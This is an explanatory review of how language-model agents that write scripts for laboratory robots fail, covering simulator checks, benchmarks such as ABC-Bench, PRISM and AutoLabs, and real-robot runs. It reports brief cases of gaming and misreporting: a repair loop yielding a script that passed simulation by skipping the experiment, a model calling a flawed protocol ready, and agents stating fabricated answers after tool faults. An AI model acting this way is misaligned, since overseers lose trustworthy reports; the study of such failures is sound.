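# Execution failures of language-model agents that control laboratory instruments

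## How a language model runs a laboratory instrument, and what can fail

A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions, calls tools or instruments, and receives their outputs. Since 2023, researchers have connected such agents to real laboratory equipment, including pipetting robots, plate readers, microscopes and robot arms. The model writes the commands, ordinary software passes them on, and motors carry them out. An execution failure is an error that appears when those commands run on an instrument or its simulator, such as a pipette drawing up air, regardless of whether the scientific plan is sound.

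Such errors can be harder to undo than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that physical work has no general equivalent, because calibration drifts, materials spill and react, and samples are lost.

### One dilution, from request to reading

Suppose someone asks an agent for a twofold dilution series of blue food dye in a 96-well plate, a plastic tray with eight rows (A to H) and twelve columns of small wells. In a twofold series, each column holds dye at half the strength of the column before it. A person has already put 200 microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre) of dye into each well of column 1, except in row H, which gets plain water and serves as a blank.

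The request leaves nearly everything open, so the model writes a protocol that supplies the missing details. The robot first puts 100 µL of water into columns 2 to 12. It then moves 100 µL from column 1 to column 2 and mixes, and repeats this from each column to the next until it reaches column 12. Finally, it discards 100 µL from column 12 so that all wells finish at the same depth. If a volume *T* goes into a volume *D* of water, the concentration falls by a factor of (*T* + *D*)/*T*. With 100 µL of each, the factor is 2, and after eleven transfers the dye is 2¹¹ = 2,048 times weaker than the stock. The model can check this arithmetic, but it only assumes that column 1 holds dye, well mixed and at the strength the person believes. Since each column is made from the previous one, an error in one column affects all the columns after it. Opentrons, a maker of pipetting robots, lists this as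 a disadvantage of serial dilution compared with direct dilution, where every concentration is made straight from the stock.

Next the protocol becomes a script for a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes between wells and tubes using pipettes with disposable plastic tips. Plates, tubes, troughs and tips are all labware, and each piece has a name in the robot's software. A script written for Opentrons' *Python Protocol API* (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a program may call) first declares which labware is in each slot of the robot's deck and which pipette it uses. It then lists commands, such as picking up a tip, aspirating 100 µL from one well and dispensing it into another. The model can check function and labware names against the software, but the script is written on the assumption that the declared plate is in the slot, that it faces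 the right way, and that the tip rack is full. Liquid volumes can also be wrong. Opentrons' *Labware* page warns that a starting volume in a script is just a label, and that the software will let a programmer label a 40 µL well as holding 50 µL and then add a second liquid.

Even the manufacturer's own examples contain mistakes of this kind. The introduction to the Python interface describes a transfer from well A1 to well B1, but the code beneath it dispenses into B2. In Opentrons' *Example Protocols*, the dilution script for the newer Flex robot gives the argument "source" twice in one command, which Python rejects. That script also moves 30 µL into 50 µL, which is fine for a demonstration but dilutes by a factor of 2.67 at each step. A model that copied these volumes for a twofold dilution would end up with dye about 48,000 times weaker than the stock.

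A script controls a machine through a driver, software that translates between a computer's operating system and a device. Anthropic previewed a common driver format for agents, the Model Hardware Standard, in August 2026, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run serial-dilution experiments about three times faster than before. Each device offers simple commands to read or set a value, plus a reference file listing what it can measure, what an agent may adjust, and which safety limits apply. Much of that file starts as notes that people write in plain language. The agent's information about the limits is therefore only as accurate as those records, and Zhu and Cai likewise object that a shared driver cannot determine accurate limits itself.

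Once the plunger moves, the driver can report that movement, but this doesn't establish that liquid moved. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the commanded, realized and observed conditions. In its hypothetical example, a 200 µL command delivers 200 µL half the time and 188 µL the other half. Anyone who records only the command sees inconsistent results and cannot tell whether the chemistry or the pipette is the cause. Weighing the liquid shows which it is. On the dye plate, the same 6% shortfall in every dye transfer, with the water delivered correctly, would leave column 12 nearly 30% too weak.

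The plate reader comes last. It shines light through each well and measures how much the liquid absorbs. For a clear dye at moderate strength, absorbance is proportional to concentration, so once the agent has subtracted the blank, each column should read half as much as the one before it. The agent receives the readings but has to assume they reflect concentration, since a bubble in the light path can also change them.

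### Bad plans, true negatives and execution failures

A plate can give disappointing results because the protocol was poor, which is not an execution failure. For example, if the stock is so dark that the first four columns exceed the reader's range, the robot has still done exactly what the protocol required.

A true negative is harder to distinguish from an execution failure. Suppose the agent tests whether table salt changes the dye's colour by running one series with salt and one without, and the readings match. If the salt was added and the reader works, this is a finding about salt. If the pipette never picked up the salt solution, the readings would also match, but the experiment would not have tested the effect of salt. Xu and colleagues would label the first case "valid negative" and the second "execution failure". They have separate labels for inconclusive trials and for valid readings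 known only as a range, such as when the last column is too faint for the reader. They also object to scoring a system with one overall number, because a badly executed experiment and a badly chosen one both lower it, and the number does not show which problem needs fixing.

### Five classes of failure

A loud failure produces an error message or stops the run. After a silent failure the run continues and reports success.

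| Class | Example on the dye plate | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated command | The script calls "dilute_row", a function the robot's software does not have | Loud |
| Wrong unit or volume | The script moves 10 µL where the protocol has 100 µL | Silent |
| Contamination | A tip wet with stock dye goes back into the water trough | Silent |
| Unnoticed equipment or handling fault | Someone sets the plate down back to front | Silent |
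| Weak recovery | The run halts halfway and the agent restarts it from the first line | The halt is loud, the damage silent |

A hallucinated command refers to a function, parameter or piece of labware that the instrument's software does not have. This is usually the least harmful class of failure, because the software tends to return an error, as the Opentrons interface does when a script refers to well H12 on a 24-well plate. But some software ignores the invalid part of a command. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures (2026)* describes an agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples meeting two conditions. The documentation misnames one filter, so the catalogue ignores it and returns a plausible count of the samples meeting only the other condition. Instrument software that ignored a misspelt mixing setting would fail the same way,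 leaving the wells unmixed without an error message.

A large volume error can be easier to catch than a smaller one. In a twofold serial dilution, each step might transfer 100 µL into 100 µL of diluent. If the agent confuses millilitres with microlitres, it may request 0.1 µL instead. The single-channel Flex pipette in Opentrons' examples works between 5 and 1,000 µL, so a simple range check would stop that transfer. A mistaken request for 10 µL would pass the check and make each step an elevenfold dilution.

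Contamination often begins with a legitimate choice. Agilent's *Utility description* for its serial-dilution software includes a setting for whether the robot changes tips after every step or keeps the same ones throughout. The effect of a dirty tip depends on which column it enters. The 100 µL left in column 12 contains as much dye as 0.05 µL of stock, so that much stock carried over on a tip would double the colour there but would not be visible in column 2.

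Handling faults, such as loading a plate back to front, happen outside the script. The pipette then draws air from an empty column, and the robot logs the transfer as done unless it can sense pressure inside the tip. Even when an error is detected, the agent may mistake its cause. Anthropic reports that researchers at Genentech, running a standard protein assay, had to guide its model Claude to see that errors from foaming samples were physical failures and not software bugs.

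Recovery means returning to a valid experimental state, which may take more than repeating the failed step. Suppose a communication error halts the run while the pipette is carrying liquid from column 6 to column 7. The agent discards the tips and restarts the script. The second run ends without an error, but it adds another 100 µL of water to columns 2 to 12. Columns 2 to 6 happen to end up at the right concentration anyway. Columns 7 to 12, however, hold 200 µL of water before any dye reaches them, so the dilution changes from twofold to threefold at column 7.

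*LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark for robots in chemistry laboratories, sorts failures into safety, logic, motion, grasping and perception. These categories suit a robot arm watched by a camera, but the benchmark's eleven subtypes don't explicitly include wrong volumes or contaminated pipette tips.

Whether a fault raises an error or passes silently matters more for a language model than it might for a technician. The best measurement comes from office-style software rather than a laboratory. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave four agents tasks with files, databases and a web server, and made a tool fail on purpose. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of them among the strongest available by then. When a tool refused permission, 78% of runs ended with the agent failing honestly and 15% with a wrong or unsupported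 answer stated as fact. When the tool returned truncated but plausible data, the share of runs ending in such an answer rose to 38%. Across the faults that returned partial or corrupted data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs where the fault occurred. A half-filled well that yields a believable absorbance is much like a truncated table, though the experiment did not test that case.

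### Where feedback can enter

An agent works in open loop when it runs a fixed list of commands without checking their physical effect, and in closed loop when it uses observations of the results to choose the next command or experiment. Most real systems use both, in different places.

Feedback can come from a check made before the run. The simplest is a simulator such as the one in Opentrons' *Execute and Simulate*, which works through a script without moving the robot and either returns a log of the commands or raises an error. It would catch "dilute_row", but not 10 µL in place of 100 µL or B2 in place of B1, since both are legal. Richer checks also track the liquid. One example is VERID, the persistent digital twin in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026). No pre-run check can detect a bubble that has not formed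 yet.

During the run, cameras, sensors and the instrument's error codes can reveal a missing tip or an empty well while there is still time to stop. This helps only if somebody has connected these signals to the agent and the agent interprets them correctly.

After the measurement, the readings provide feedback. On the dye plate, a ratio other than 2 between neighbouring columns strongly suggests a fault but does little to identify it. A ratio of 3, for example, could mean too much water or too little dye. Xu and colleagues choose the check according to what is in doubt, using a blank for contamination and a balance for delivery. They note that reading the plate again can expose a detector error but cannot correct a doubtful preparation. The plate has also been used up by then.

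### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built around OpenAI's GPT-4. The model acted as a "Planner" with four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation, and run an experiment. It wrote scripts for the OT-2, an Opentrons liquid handler, and for Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose customers operate its instruments remotely through the company's own programming language. Given instructions in plain English, it coloured every other row of a plate and drew a yellow rectangle and a blue diagonal.

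The Planner relied heavily on the instrument's documentation. The researchers put the OT-2's "Getting Started" page into the Planner's standing instructions. They converted the other sections into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, so that a question from the Planner retrieved the sections closest in meaning. This mattered most for the heater–shaker, a module that warms and shakes a plate, because Opentrons released it after GPT-4's training data ended. In its script the Planner used a wrong method name for the module, which is the most benign kind of hallucinated command because it is easy to notice and can be fixed by a lookup. The Planner then consulted the documentation and corrected the script, which ran.

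People still carried the plates, although Boiko and colleagues say those people made none of the decisions in that experiment. In another test, the system had to use absorption spectra to work out which of three wells held the red, yellow and blue dyes, and it succeeded only after a person prompted it to consider how colours absorb light. Zhu and Cai class the system overall as semi-autonomous, and add that a handful of demonstrations cannot show how often rare faults occur.

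One silent failure occurred at Emerald Cloud Lab. The generated code successfully ran a caffeine standard through a liquid chromatograph, which separates a mixture and records its components as they emerge, but the results showed that an air bubble had gone in with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a reason to develop automated quality control for cloud laboratories.

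## Generated robot scripts tested in simulators

Researchers can test generated scripts repeatedly in a simulator without wasting samples. Several groups have used the simulator that Opentrons supplies for its OT-2 and Flex liquid handlers. It is good at exposing hallucinated commands, but a script that passes may still not produce a working experiment. A few groups have tested this on real robots.

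### What the simulator checks

The simulator catches syntax errors, calls to functions that do not exist, and wrong labware names. When a script loads labware, the software looks for a stored definition whose name matches exactly, so loading "corning_96_well_plate_360ul" instead of "corning_96_wellplate_360ul_flat" causes an error, although a person would understand both names. The simulator also tracks some of the robot's state. It raises an error if the script aspirates before picking up a tip or specifies more liquid than the pipette can hold.

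Its tracking of liquid is much weaker. Opentrons says its software tracks the volume in a well only if the script declares a starting volume, and otherwise treats the volume as unknown. In Protocol Designer, the company's no-code tool for building protocols, a step that takes more liquid than a well contains produces only a warning. Opentrons says that users can run a protocol despite such warnings, and that the robot will dispense the chosen volume even if it overflows the well.

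The simulation does not check the actual deck, so its log is the same even if there is dye in the water trough or a tip missing from the rack. K-Dense's *opentrons-integration skill*, a guidance file for AI agents, lists other things that simulation cannot verify, including calibration, liquid properties, seals left in place and some collisions. The simulator also does not check a script against the rules of a particular assay. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OT-2 has no pressure-based monitoring of aspiration and that laboratories typically run it open loop, so even a real run may not reveal a missing liquid.

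In March 2026 Opentrons announced a visual preview that lets scientists step through a generated protocol before the robot moves and see pipette positions, liquid volumes and tip use. A scientist watching closely could notice dye going into well B2 instead of B1. But the preview runs without a connection to the robot, according to Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization*, so it can only show the deck as defined in the script, which may not match the real one.

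### Repairing scripts from error messages

An error message can help a language model correct a script because it often identifies the faulty line. In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2023. The task was to replace the medium (nutrient liquid) on a plate of cultured cells. A program sent the request to the model, extracted the script from the answer and ran it in the OT-2 simulator. If the simulator raised an error, the program sent the message back and asked for a corrected script. Each session allowed five attempts, and success meant only that the simulator finished without an error.

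The researchers wrote two versions of the request. One listed every step and gave the exact labware names. The other stated the goal and used general terms such as "6 well plate", roughly as a senior scientist might brief a student.

| Request | Model | Sessions | Passed at first attempt | Passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Step by step | GPT-4 | 22 | 13 | 21 |
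| Goal only | GPT-3.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal only | GPT-4 | 17 | 3 | 12 |

When the request was vague and stated only a goal, GPT-4's script passed on the first attempt in three of 17 sessions, and in nine more after the model received error messages. Five of the six GPT-4 sessions in the table that never passed ended because OpenAI's service was overloaded.

The two models also made different kinds of errors. With the step-by-step request, GPT-3.5 made 38 failed attempts, half of which were syntax errors. Another six failed because the script named a different software version from the one installed. GPT-4 made no syntax errors in its first ten sessions. Its seven failures in those sessions were either requests for a file that did not exist or protocols that Python could run but the robot could not. The missing file may often have been a labware definition, since the software looks definitions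 up by name.

GPT-3.5's repairs were erratic. Its five successful sessions took two, three, four, four and five attempts. In one unsuccessful session, the first script was valid Python, but its protocol was infeasible. While trying to fix the protocol, the model broke the working code, producing versions with a syntax error, an indentation error, another syntax error and finally a runtime error.

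A more serious problem appeared when Inagaki and colleagues tried a longer protocol, a standard cell viability test from Opentrons' public library. The loop produced a script that passed the simulation, but the researchers read it and found that it only avoided the errors and did not carry out the experiment. The loop makes this kind of silent failure more likely because the model can remove an error message either by correcting the faulty transfer or by writing a script that never attempts it. A program that stops at the first clean run cannot distinguish between these two changes unless it also compares the run log with the requested steps.

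Longer protocols also caused trouble in a follow-up by several of the same researchers. *Constraint-aware labware layout generation from natural language for heterogeneous laboratory robots* (Tahara-Arai, Inagaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a protocol, lists the labware and decides where each item goes on the deck. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, extracted the labware list. A language model then wrote the OT-2 script, with up to ten attempts to fix errors. For a simple task, mixing blue and red food colouring in different proportions, the extraction worked in nine of ten trials, and all the resulting scripts passed simulation.

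The harder task was to prepare a plate for quantitative PCR (qPCR), an assay that measures how much of a DNA sequence a sample contains by copying it repeatedly. One of ten trials produced a script that passed. Five trials failed while the model was still listing the labware, because the accumulated corrections and intermediate outputs exceeded its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In the other four, the model invented labware names and the simulator rejected them. The researchers also saw a script that used a different deck layout from the one their system had worked out.

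Tahara-Arai and colleagues conclude that the error loop helped only modestly on the qPCR protocol, and that the main obstacle was the model's inability to write a long, consistent script. This is compatible with GPT-4's high pass rate in 2023, which came from one short procedure where an error message about one line was often enough to correct the script. In a script with many tubes, plates and primers, fixing one name can leave others inconsistent, and every round of correction adds more text. The researchers expect newer models to do better, and the 2026 results support this for scripts of moderate length.

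### ABC-Bench's robot task

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on writing an OT-2 script for Gibson assembly, a routine method of joining pieces of DNA, using a commercial kit. The agent received a description of the deck, the contents of each well and the kit's manual. It could run code, search the web and use the Opentrons simulator, and was told to fix any simulator errors before submitting.

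An automatic grader then checked the submitted script against several criteria and gave partial credit for each one it met:

- The script runs.
- It loads suitable labware and modules.
- It calculates the right volumes of DNA and reagents.
- It makes the correct transfers and incubates the mixture correctly.

This is a much better test than checking only whether the script runs without errors, because a script that avoided errors by leaving out the experiment would lose most of its marks. Each model attempted the task ten times.

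| Model or group | Mean score (1.00 is perfect) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Human experts (n = 9) | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Judging by the standard errors, Claude Opus 4.6's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it probably lost a little credit in many runs. GPT-5.4 refused the task once, and its scores in the other nine runs had a standard deviation of about 0.36. That is a very wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1, as would be expected if some scripts were excellent and others hardly worked. Even a model that scored perfectly in all ten runs may sometimes fail, because a model with a 74% chance of writing a perfect script would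 still produce ten in a row about one time in twenty.

The expert score of 0.20 needs more caution than the other scores. The experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, with at least one year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python. They had up to five hours and could not use AI. They worked on an older version of the task, with a different arrangement of reagents and more hints about the method, and Liu and colleagues graded them against that version. The experts' instructions did not mention a simulator. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but they suspect that early feedback would have raised the experts' scores. The score therefore measures how well biologists who can program wrote a robot script under those conditions, not how often they would succeed at the bench, where most of them would presumably pipette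 by hand.

### Three assemblies on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also ran the task in a laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a Flex robot. They used a commercial assembly kit and the manufacturer's positive-control DNA, so a correct procedure should work.

A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and webcam photographs showing where the plates, tips and modules were on the deck. The assistant also told the model the DNA's concentration and which wells held the DNA and reagents. The model had to calculate every transfer volume and write the script. The assistant then tried to load the script unchanged and returned the exact error message if loading failed.

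Most of the errors were hallucinated commands. The model got exact labware identifiers wrong, such as the name of a particular brand of 96-well plate, and wrote improper commands for the gripper, the attachment that moves plates around the deck. It consistently corrected these errors in one iteration after receiving the error message. Once a script loaded, the robot ran it without further trouble. The researchers put the products into bacteria and had the resulting DNA sequenced, which confirmed the expected assembly in all three experiments.

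Liu and colleagues report a higher success rate on the robot than in the simulator. This is surprising, since a physical run can fail in every way a simulated one can, and in many others. They attribute the difference to the model not always testing its work thoroughly in the simulated task, although it had the simulator. In the laboratory, the assistant kept returning errors until the script loaded, so the physical runs included a compulsory pre-run check, much like the loop that Inagaki and colleagues built in 2023.

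This is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately. The two settings also differed in the robot, the kit, the photographs and the measure of success. An assembly reaction may still work with a volume that an automatic grader marks as wrong. The published table of scores does not include o4-mini-high, so the size of the gap is unknown. A fair test would run the same model on the same simulated task twice, once with the check optional and once with it enforced.

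The model used the photographs only to write the script, which then ran in open loop. If a well had been empty, the model would have received no information about it until the sequencing results came back.

### From a clean script to a working experiment

Tahara-Arai and colleagues also ran two of their scripts on a real OT-2. The first was one of the nine food-colouring scripts, and a plate reader confirmed the intended gradient. The second was the only qPCR script that had passed. The wells with human DNA gave the expected signals for all three genes tested. The run also included water-only wells to check for contamination, which a simulator cannot do. For one gene, the signal appeared about 16 cycles later in these wells than in the wells with DNA, a very large difference because each cycle roughly doubles the DNA. The water-only wells showed no signal for the second gene and a very late,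 weak one for the third.

Including the three assemblies, five scripts passed the software checks, ran on a robot and gave the expected result. This is encouraging, but a true success rate of only 55% would still produce five successes out of five about one time in twenty. The scripts also covered three different tasks, on decks that people had set up carefully. These results suggest that a script that passes the software checks has a good chance of working if the protocol is short and well documented and the right liquids are in the right wells.

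The food-colouring experiment also shows that a script can run cleanly in the simulator without matching the original request. The instruction, as Tahara-Arai and colleagues quote it, specified eleven mixtures, from 300:0 to 0:300 in steps of 30 µL, but assigned them to ten wells. It also placed those ten wells in the first column of a 96-well plate, though that column has only eight. Legal scripts therefore had to depart from the wording somewhere, and the simulator accepted them all because it checks scripts against the robot's software and does not receive the request.

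A script can pass simulation and still fail before the robot moves. In *Autonomous Liquid-handling Robotics Scripting for Accessible and Responsible Protein Engineering* (2025), Gao, Luo and colleagues describe LabscriptAI, a system of cooperating agents that write and check scripts for liquid handlers. Its benchmark has 55 tasks at four levels of difficulty, for more than one make of robot. LabscriptAI's scripts passed simulation 89.1% of the time, equivalent to 49 of the 55 tasks. It outperformed OpentronsAI, a commercial product, and direct use of GPT-5, Claude 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader commenting on the preprint had seen scripts pass simulation and then raise errors as soon as they were uploaded to the robot, and asked how many of LabscriptAI's would run on the machine. Such errors can occur when the robot has a different software version from the computer that ran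 the simulation, or lacks a custom labware definition stored on that computer.

LabscriptAI's use in production is better evidence than simulator tests because it shows that its scripts can work on real equipment. The system automated making and measuring 298 variants of green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. Fifty-three teams from five countries had designed the variants for a student challenge, and the best one performed about as well as an extensively optimized reference protein. Gao, Luo and colleagues also used the system to coordinate an enzyme-engineering project between a large automated facility and smaller robots inside fume hoods, and found an enzyme variant with seven times the catalytic efficiency. But people supervised the work, and the failure rate can't be determined from a finished project because scripts that fail can be fixed and rerun.

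The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) introduces the laboratory's AutoLabs system, which translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot called Big Kahuna. The trade publication R&D World reports that the final system's instructions loaded every time for four of five test experiments, the simplest of which prepared a calibration sample. The physical robot could fully execute only two of the five, so at least two experiments loaded every time but could not run to the end. The cause could lie in the robot's hardware rather than the agent's instructions.

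### What a perfect score means for biological risk

ABC-Bench is meant to help people judge whether AI systems could assist with dangerous biology, and major AI companies have used it to test their models. A perfect score on the robot task is evidence that the model can reliably write the robot script when given a published protocol, a description of the deck and a simulator. Programming this kind of robot therefore no longer seems to be much of a barrier, at least for well-documented procedures. The three physical assemblies strengthen that conclusion, because an older model managed the same kind of work with real liquid.

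The score does not cover the laboratory work that somebody still has to do, such as obtaining the equipment and materials, loading the right liquid into the right well, noticing a bubble and working out why a reaction failed. Liu and colleagues say the benchmark's most important limitation is that an agent can largely complete its tasks by writing code. The comparison with experts is little evidence of how agents would do at this other work, since the nine experts were also writing code.

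Two models have also reached the maximum score, so the task can no longer measure improvement in them or their successors. A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 scored below the older Claude Opus 4, which suggests that the task partly measures whether a model checks its work. If Liu and colleagues are right about the physical runs, a few lines of code that return each error message to the model could raise a score of 0.73 much closer to 1. An assessor who wants to rule out a capability should add that code before running the test.

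## Protocols checked by experts for volumes, amounts and missing steps

A simulator accepts a wrong volume if it is legal. Setty and colleagues point out that a protocol with a wrong volume can run without an error and spoil every measurement that follows. To find such mistakes, several groups have compared the instructions that language models write with protocols that experts wrote or approved.

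### How a dilution goes wrong

Most volumes in a dilution come from the equation C₁V₁ = C₂V₂, where C₁ is the strength of the stock, V₁ the volume of stock to use, C₂ the strength wanted and V₂ the final volume. Each side equals the amount of dye, which stays the same when water is added. If the stock holds 10 milligrams of blue dye per millilitre (mg/mL) and a well should end up with 80 µL at 1 mg/mL, then V₁ = (1 × 80)/10 = 8 µL, and the other 72 µL is water.

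If the agent calculates with an incorrect stock concentration of 5 mg/mL, the same equation gives 16 µL of stock and 64 µL of water. The total is still 80 µL and the robot can make both transfers, but the dye comes out at 2 mg/mL, twice as strong as intended. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct. Unit conversion errors can be just as hard to notice, and a nanolitre conversion error occurred in a real campaign that used GPT-5.

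Volume limits can also rule out a single-step dilution. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, told their models to transfer at least 5 µL at a time and to put no more than 100 µL in a well. For a target of 0.25 mg/mL, the equation gives 2 µL of stock, which is below the minimum. At that volume, a pipetting error of half a microlitre would change the amount of dye by 25%, compared with about 6% for the 8 µL transfer. Scaling everything up until the stock transfer reaches 5 µL would take 195 µL of water and fill the well to twice the limit. A correct protocol therefore needs an intermediate dilution. Mixing 10 µL of stock with 40 µL of water gives 2 mg/mL, and adding 10 µL of that to 70 µL of water gives 0.25 mg/mL.

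An expert who knows the true concentration of the stock solution can catch all these errors by reading the protocol. But the expert grades only the written instructions, so a perfect protocol gets full marks even if the run later fails.

### Volumes given and volumes calculated

PRISM is a system from Argonne National Laboratory that plans a protocol, turns it into robot commands and tests those commands in a 3D simulation. In January 2026, Hsu and colleagues reported testing its planning stage with five models. The main task was a qPCR assay on an OT-2 using a commercial kit, with DNA in two wells and two control wells without it.

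One version of the request gave every volume and well. The other gave the goal and the laboratory's limits, so the model had to work out the volumes from the manufacturer's recipe. This is difficult when the recipe calls for too small a volume of an ingredient, such as 3 µL, because the model then has to scale up the whole reaction without changing any concentration.

The researchers gave each request both to a single agent and to a team of agents that searched for the recipe, planned, criticised and corrected. They graded the protocols on six criteria when the request gave the volumes, and on eight when it gave only the goal. The criteria included volumes, choice of pipette and the exact wording of each line. The researchers summarised the grades as an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect protocol. The formula is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct items, FP the number of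 superfluous ones and FN the number of missing ones.

| Model | Team, volumes given | Team, goal only | Single agent, volumes given | Single agent, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67, wrong volumes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.77, wrong volumes | 0.91 | 0.67, wrong volumes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.77, wrong volumes | 0.80 | 0.55, wrong volumes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.40, wrong volumes and limits broken | 0.91 | 0.67 |
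| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67, wrong volumes | 0.22, wrong volumes and limits broken | 0.80 | 0.67 |

One protocol in ten had wrong volumes when the request supplied them, compared with seven in ten when the models had to calculate them. Both Gemini models also broke the limits on transfer size or well capacity when they worked in a team.

The F1 scores are less informative because they depend only on how many criteria a protocol met, so a badly worded line lowers the score as much as a wrong volume. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 0.67 as single agents working from the goal, although GPT-5 had the volumes wrong and Gemini had them right. GPT-5 also had an advantage on the PCR task, because Hsu and colleagues used the GPT-5 agent team's protocol as the reference after a biologist validated it.

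Each model had up to three rounds of correction. GPT-5 needed no corrections in three of the four settings and two rounds in the fourth, where it worked as a single agent from the goal. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded after two rounds when it worked in a team and was given the volumes. The other 15 combinations of model and setting never produced a fully correct protocol, though some of the remaining faults were minor formatting errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made their protocols worse in extra rounds by adding redundant steps, scaling volumes to impractical levels or changing correct actions.

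The second task was Cell Painting, a longer assay that stains different parts of cells with fluorescent dyes and depends on the order of staining and washing. Single agents often left out reagents or misplaced steps. The team of agents kept the sequence intact, according to the biologist who reviewed the protocols. The researchers gave no scores for this comparison and did not run the assay.

### What PRISM's simulation adds

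After planning, a model converts the English steps into commands for several machines, including the liquid handler, a robot arm, a thermocycler (which heats and cools the plate for PCR) and a plate reader. Hsu and colleagues added a sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for this stage. All the models except GPT-5 failed to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before putting the plate in.

The simulation detects collisions, missing plates and positions the arm cannot reach, and it returns a description of the problem in English. After one error message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake and passed on their second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance in the message, so they needed a third run.

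Asking a model to review its own work was a poor substitute for simulation. With the simulation switched off, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to look for mistakes, the model found the conflict and rearranged the plates, but it then reported that the protocol was ready even though the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines.

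The simulation does not model liquids, however, so it cannot catch a wrong volume. It also passed a protocol from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that omitted the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the reading, and a researcher had to point this out. One PCR protocol later ran on the real machines. The wells with DNA gave a strong signal, the controls stayed at baseline, and the values were consistent with those from a scientist pipetting by hand.

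### Which additions helped AutoLabs

A pass or fail on volumes does not show how far off they were. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, measured the size of the errors in that system's instructions for the Big Kahuna robot. They wrote correct procedures for five experiments, from 6 to 21 steps long:

1. Eight calibration samples.
2. A set of electrolyte solutions.
3. A synthesis on one plate.
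4. A synthesis with diluted samples on a second plate.
5. A two-plate synthesis with timed reactions.

The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and its small reasoning model o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Both models are much older than those in use in December 2026. The researchers ran each of 20 configurations ten times. The configurations differed in their use of reasoning, number of agents, calculation tools and method of self-correction. Whenever an agent asked a question, it received an automated reply to use its best judgment.

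One measure was an F1 score for the steps. The other compared the amount of each chemical in each vial with the correct amount, then divided the root-mean-square error by the range of correct amounts. If the correct amounts run from 0 to 1,000 µL, a score of 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of 30 µL. That would hardly matter for 900 µL of water but would ruin a 10 µL addition, so a protocol can have a low score despite a serious error in a minor ingredient.

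Reasoning made the largest difference. Using o3-mini throughout cut the error in amounts by 75% with a single agent and by 83% with several. The electrolyte experiment shows why. One ingredient came as a 1% solution, and the configurations without reasoning treated it as the pure substance. This mistake would deliver a hundredth of the intended amount, and the robot would accept the transfer. The configurations with reasoning accounted for the dilution, and their error in that experiment was 82% lower with a single agent and 89% lower with several.

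Dividing the work among several agents had a less consistent effect. A team with reasoning, tools and a fixed list of checks had the lowest error in amounts, about 0.03, but a single agent with the same aids had the best score for steps, about 0.87. Teams in which every agent used o3-mini scored 0.80 on steps, compared with 0.86 for teams in which only one did. The all-o3-mini teams tended to split the water into several additions, which wastes robot time but can still leave the right total in the vial.

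The researchers had designed one of the calculation tools for the two-plate syntheses. The tools helped with those syntheses but made the one-plate synthesis worse. In the one-plate experiment, the agent needed the concentration of a 28% stock solution. The tool was supposed to read the percentage from the chemical's name, but the agent left out "28%" when it passed the name. The tool therefore used the wrong concentration, which made the volumes wrong. Agents that used o3-mini throughout rarely called the tools.

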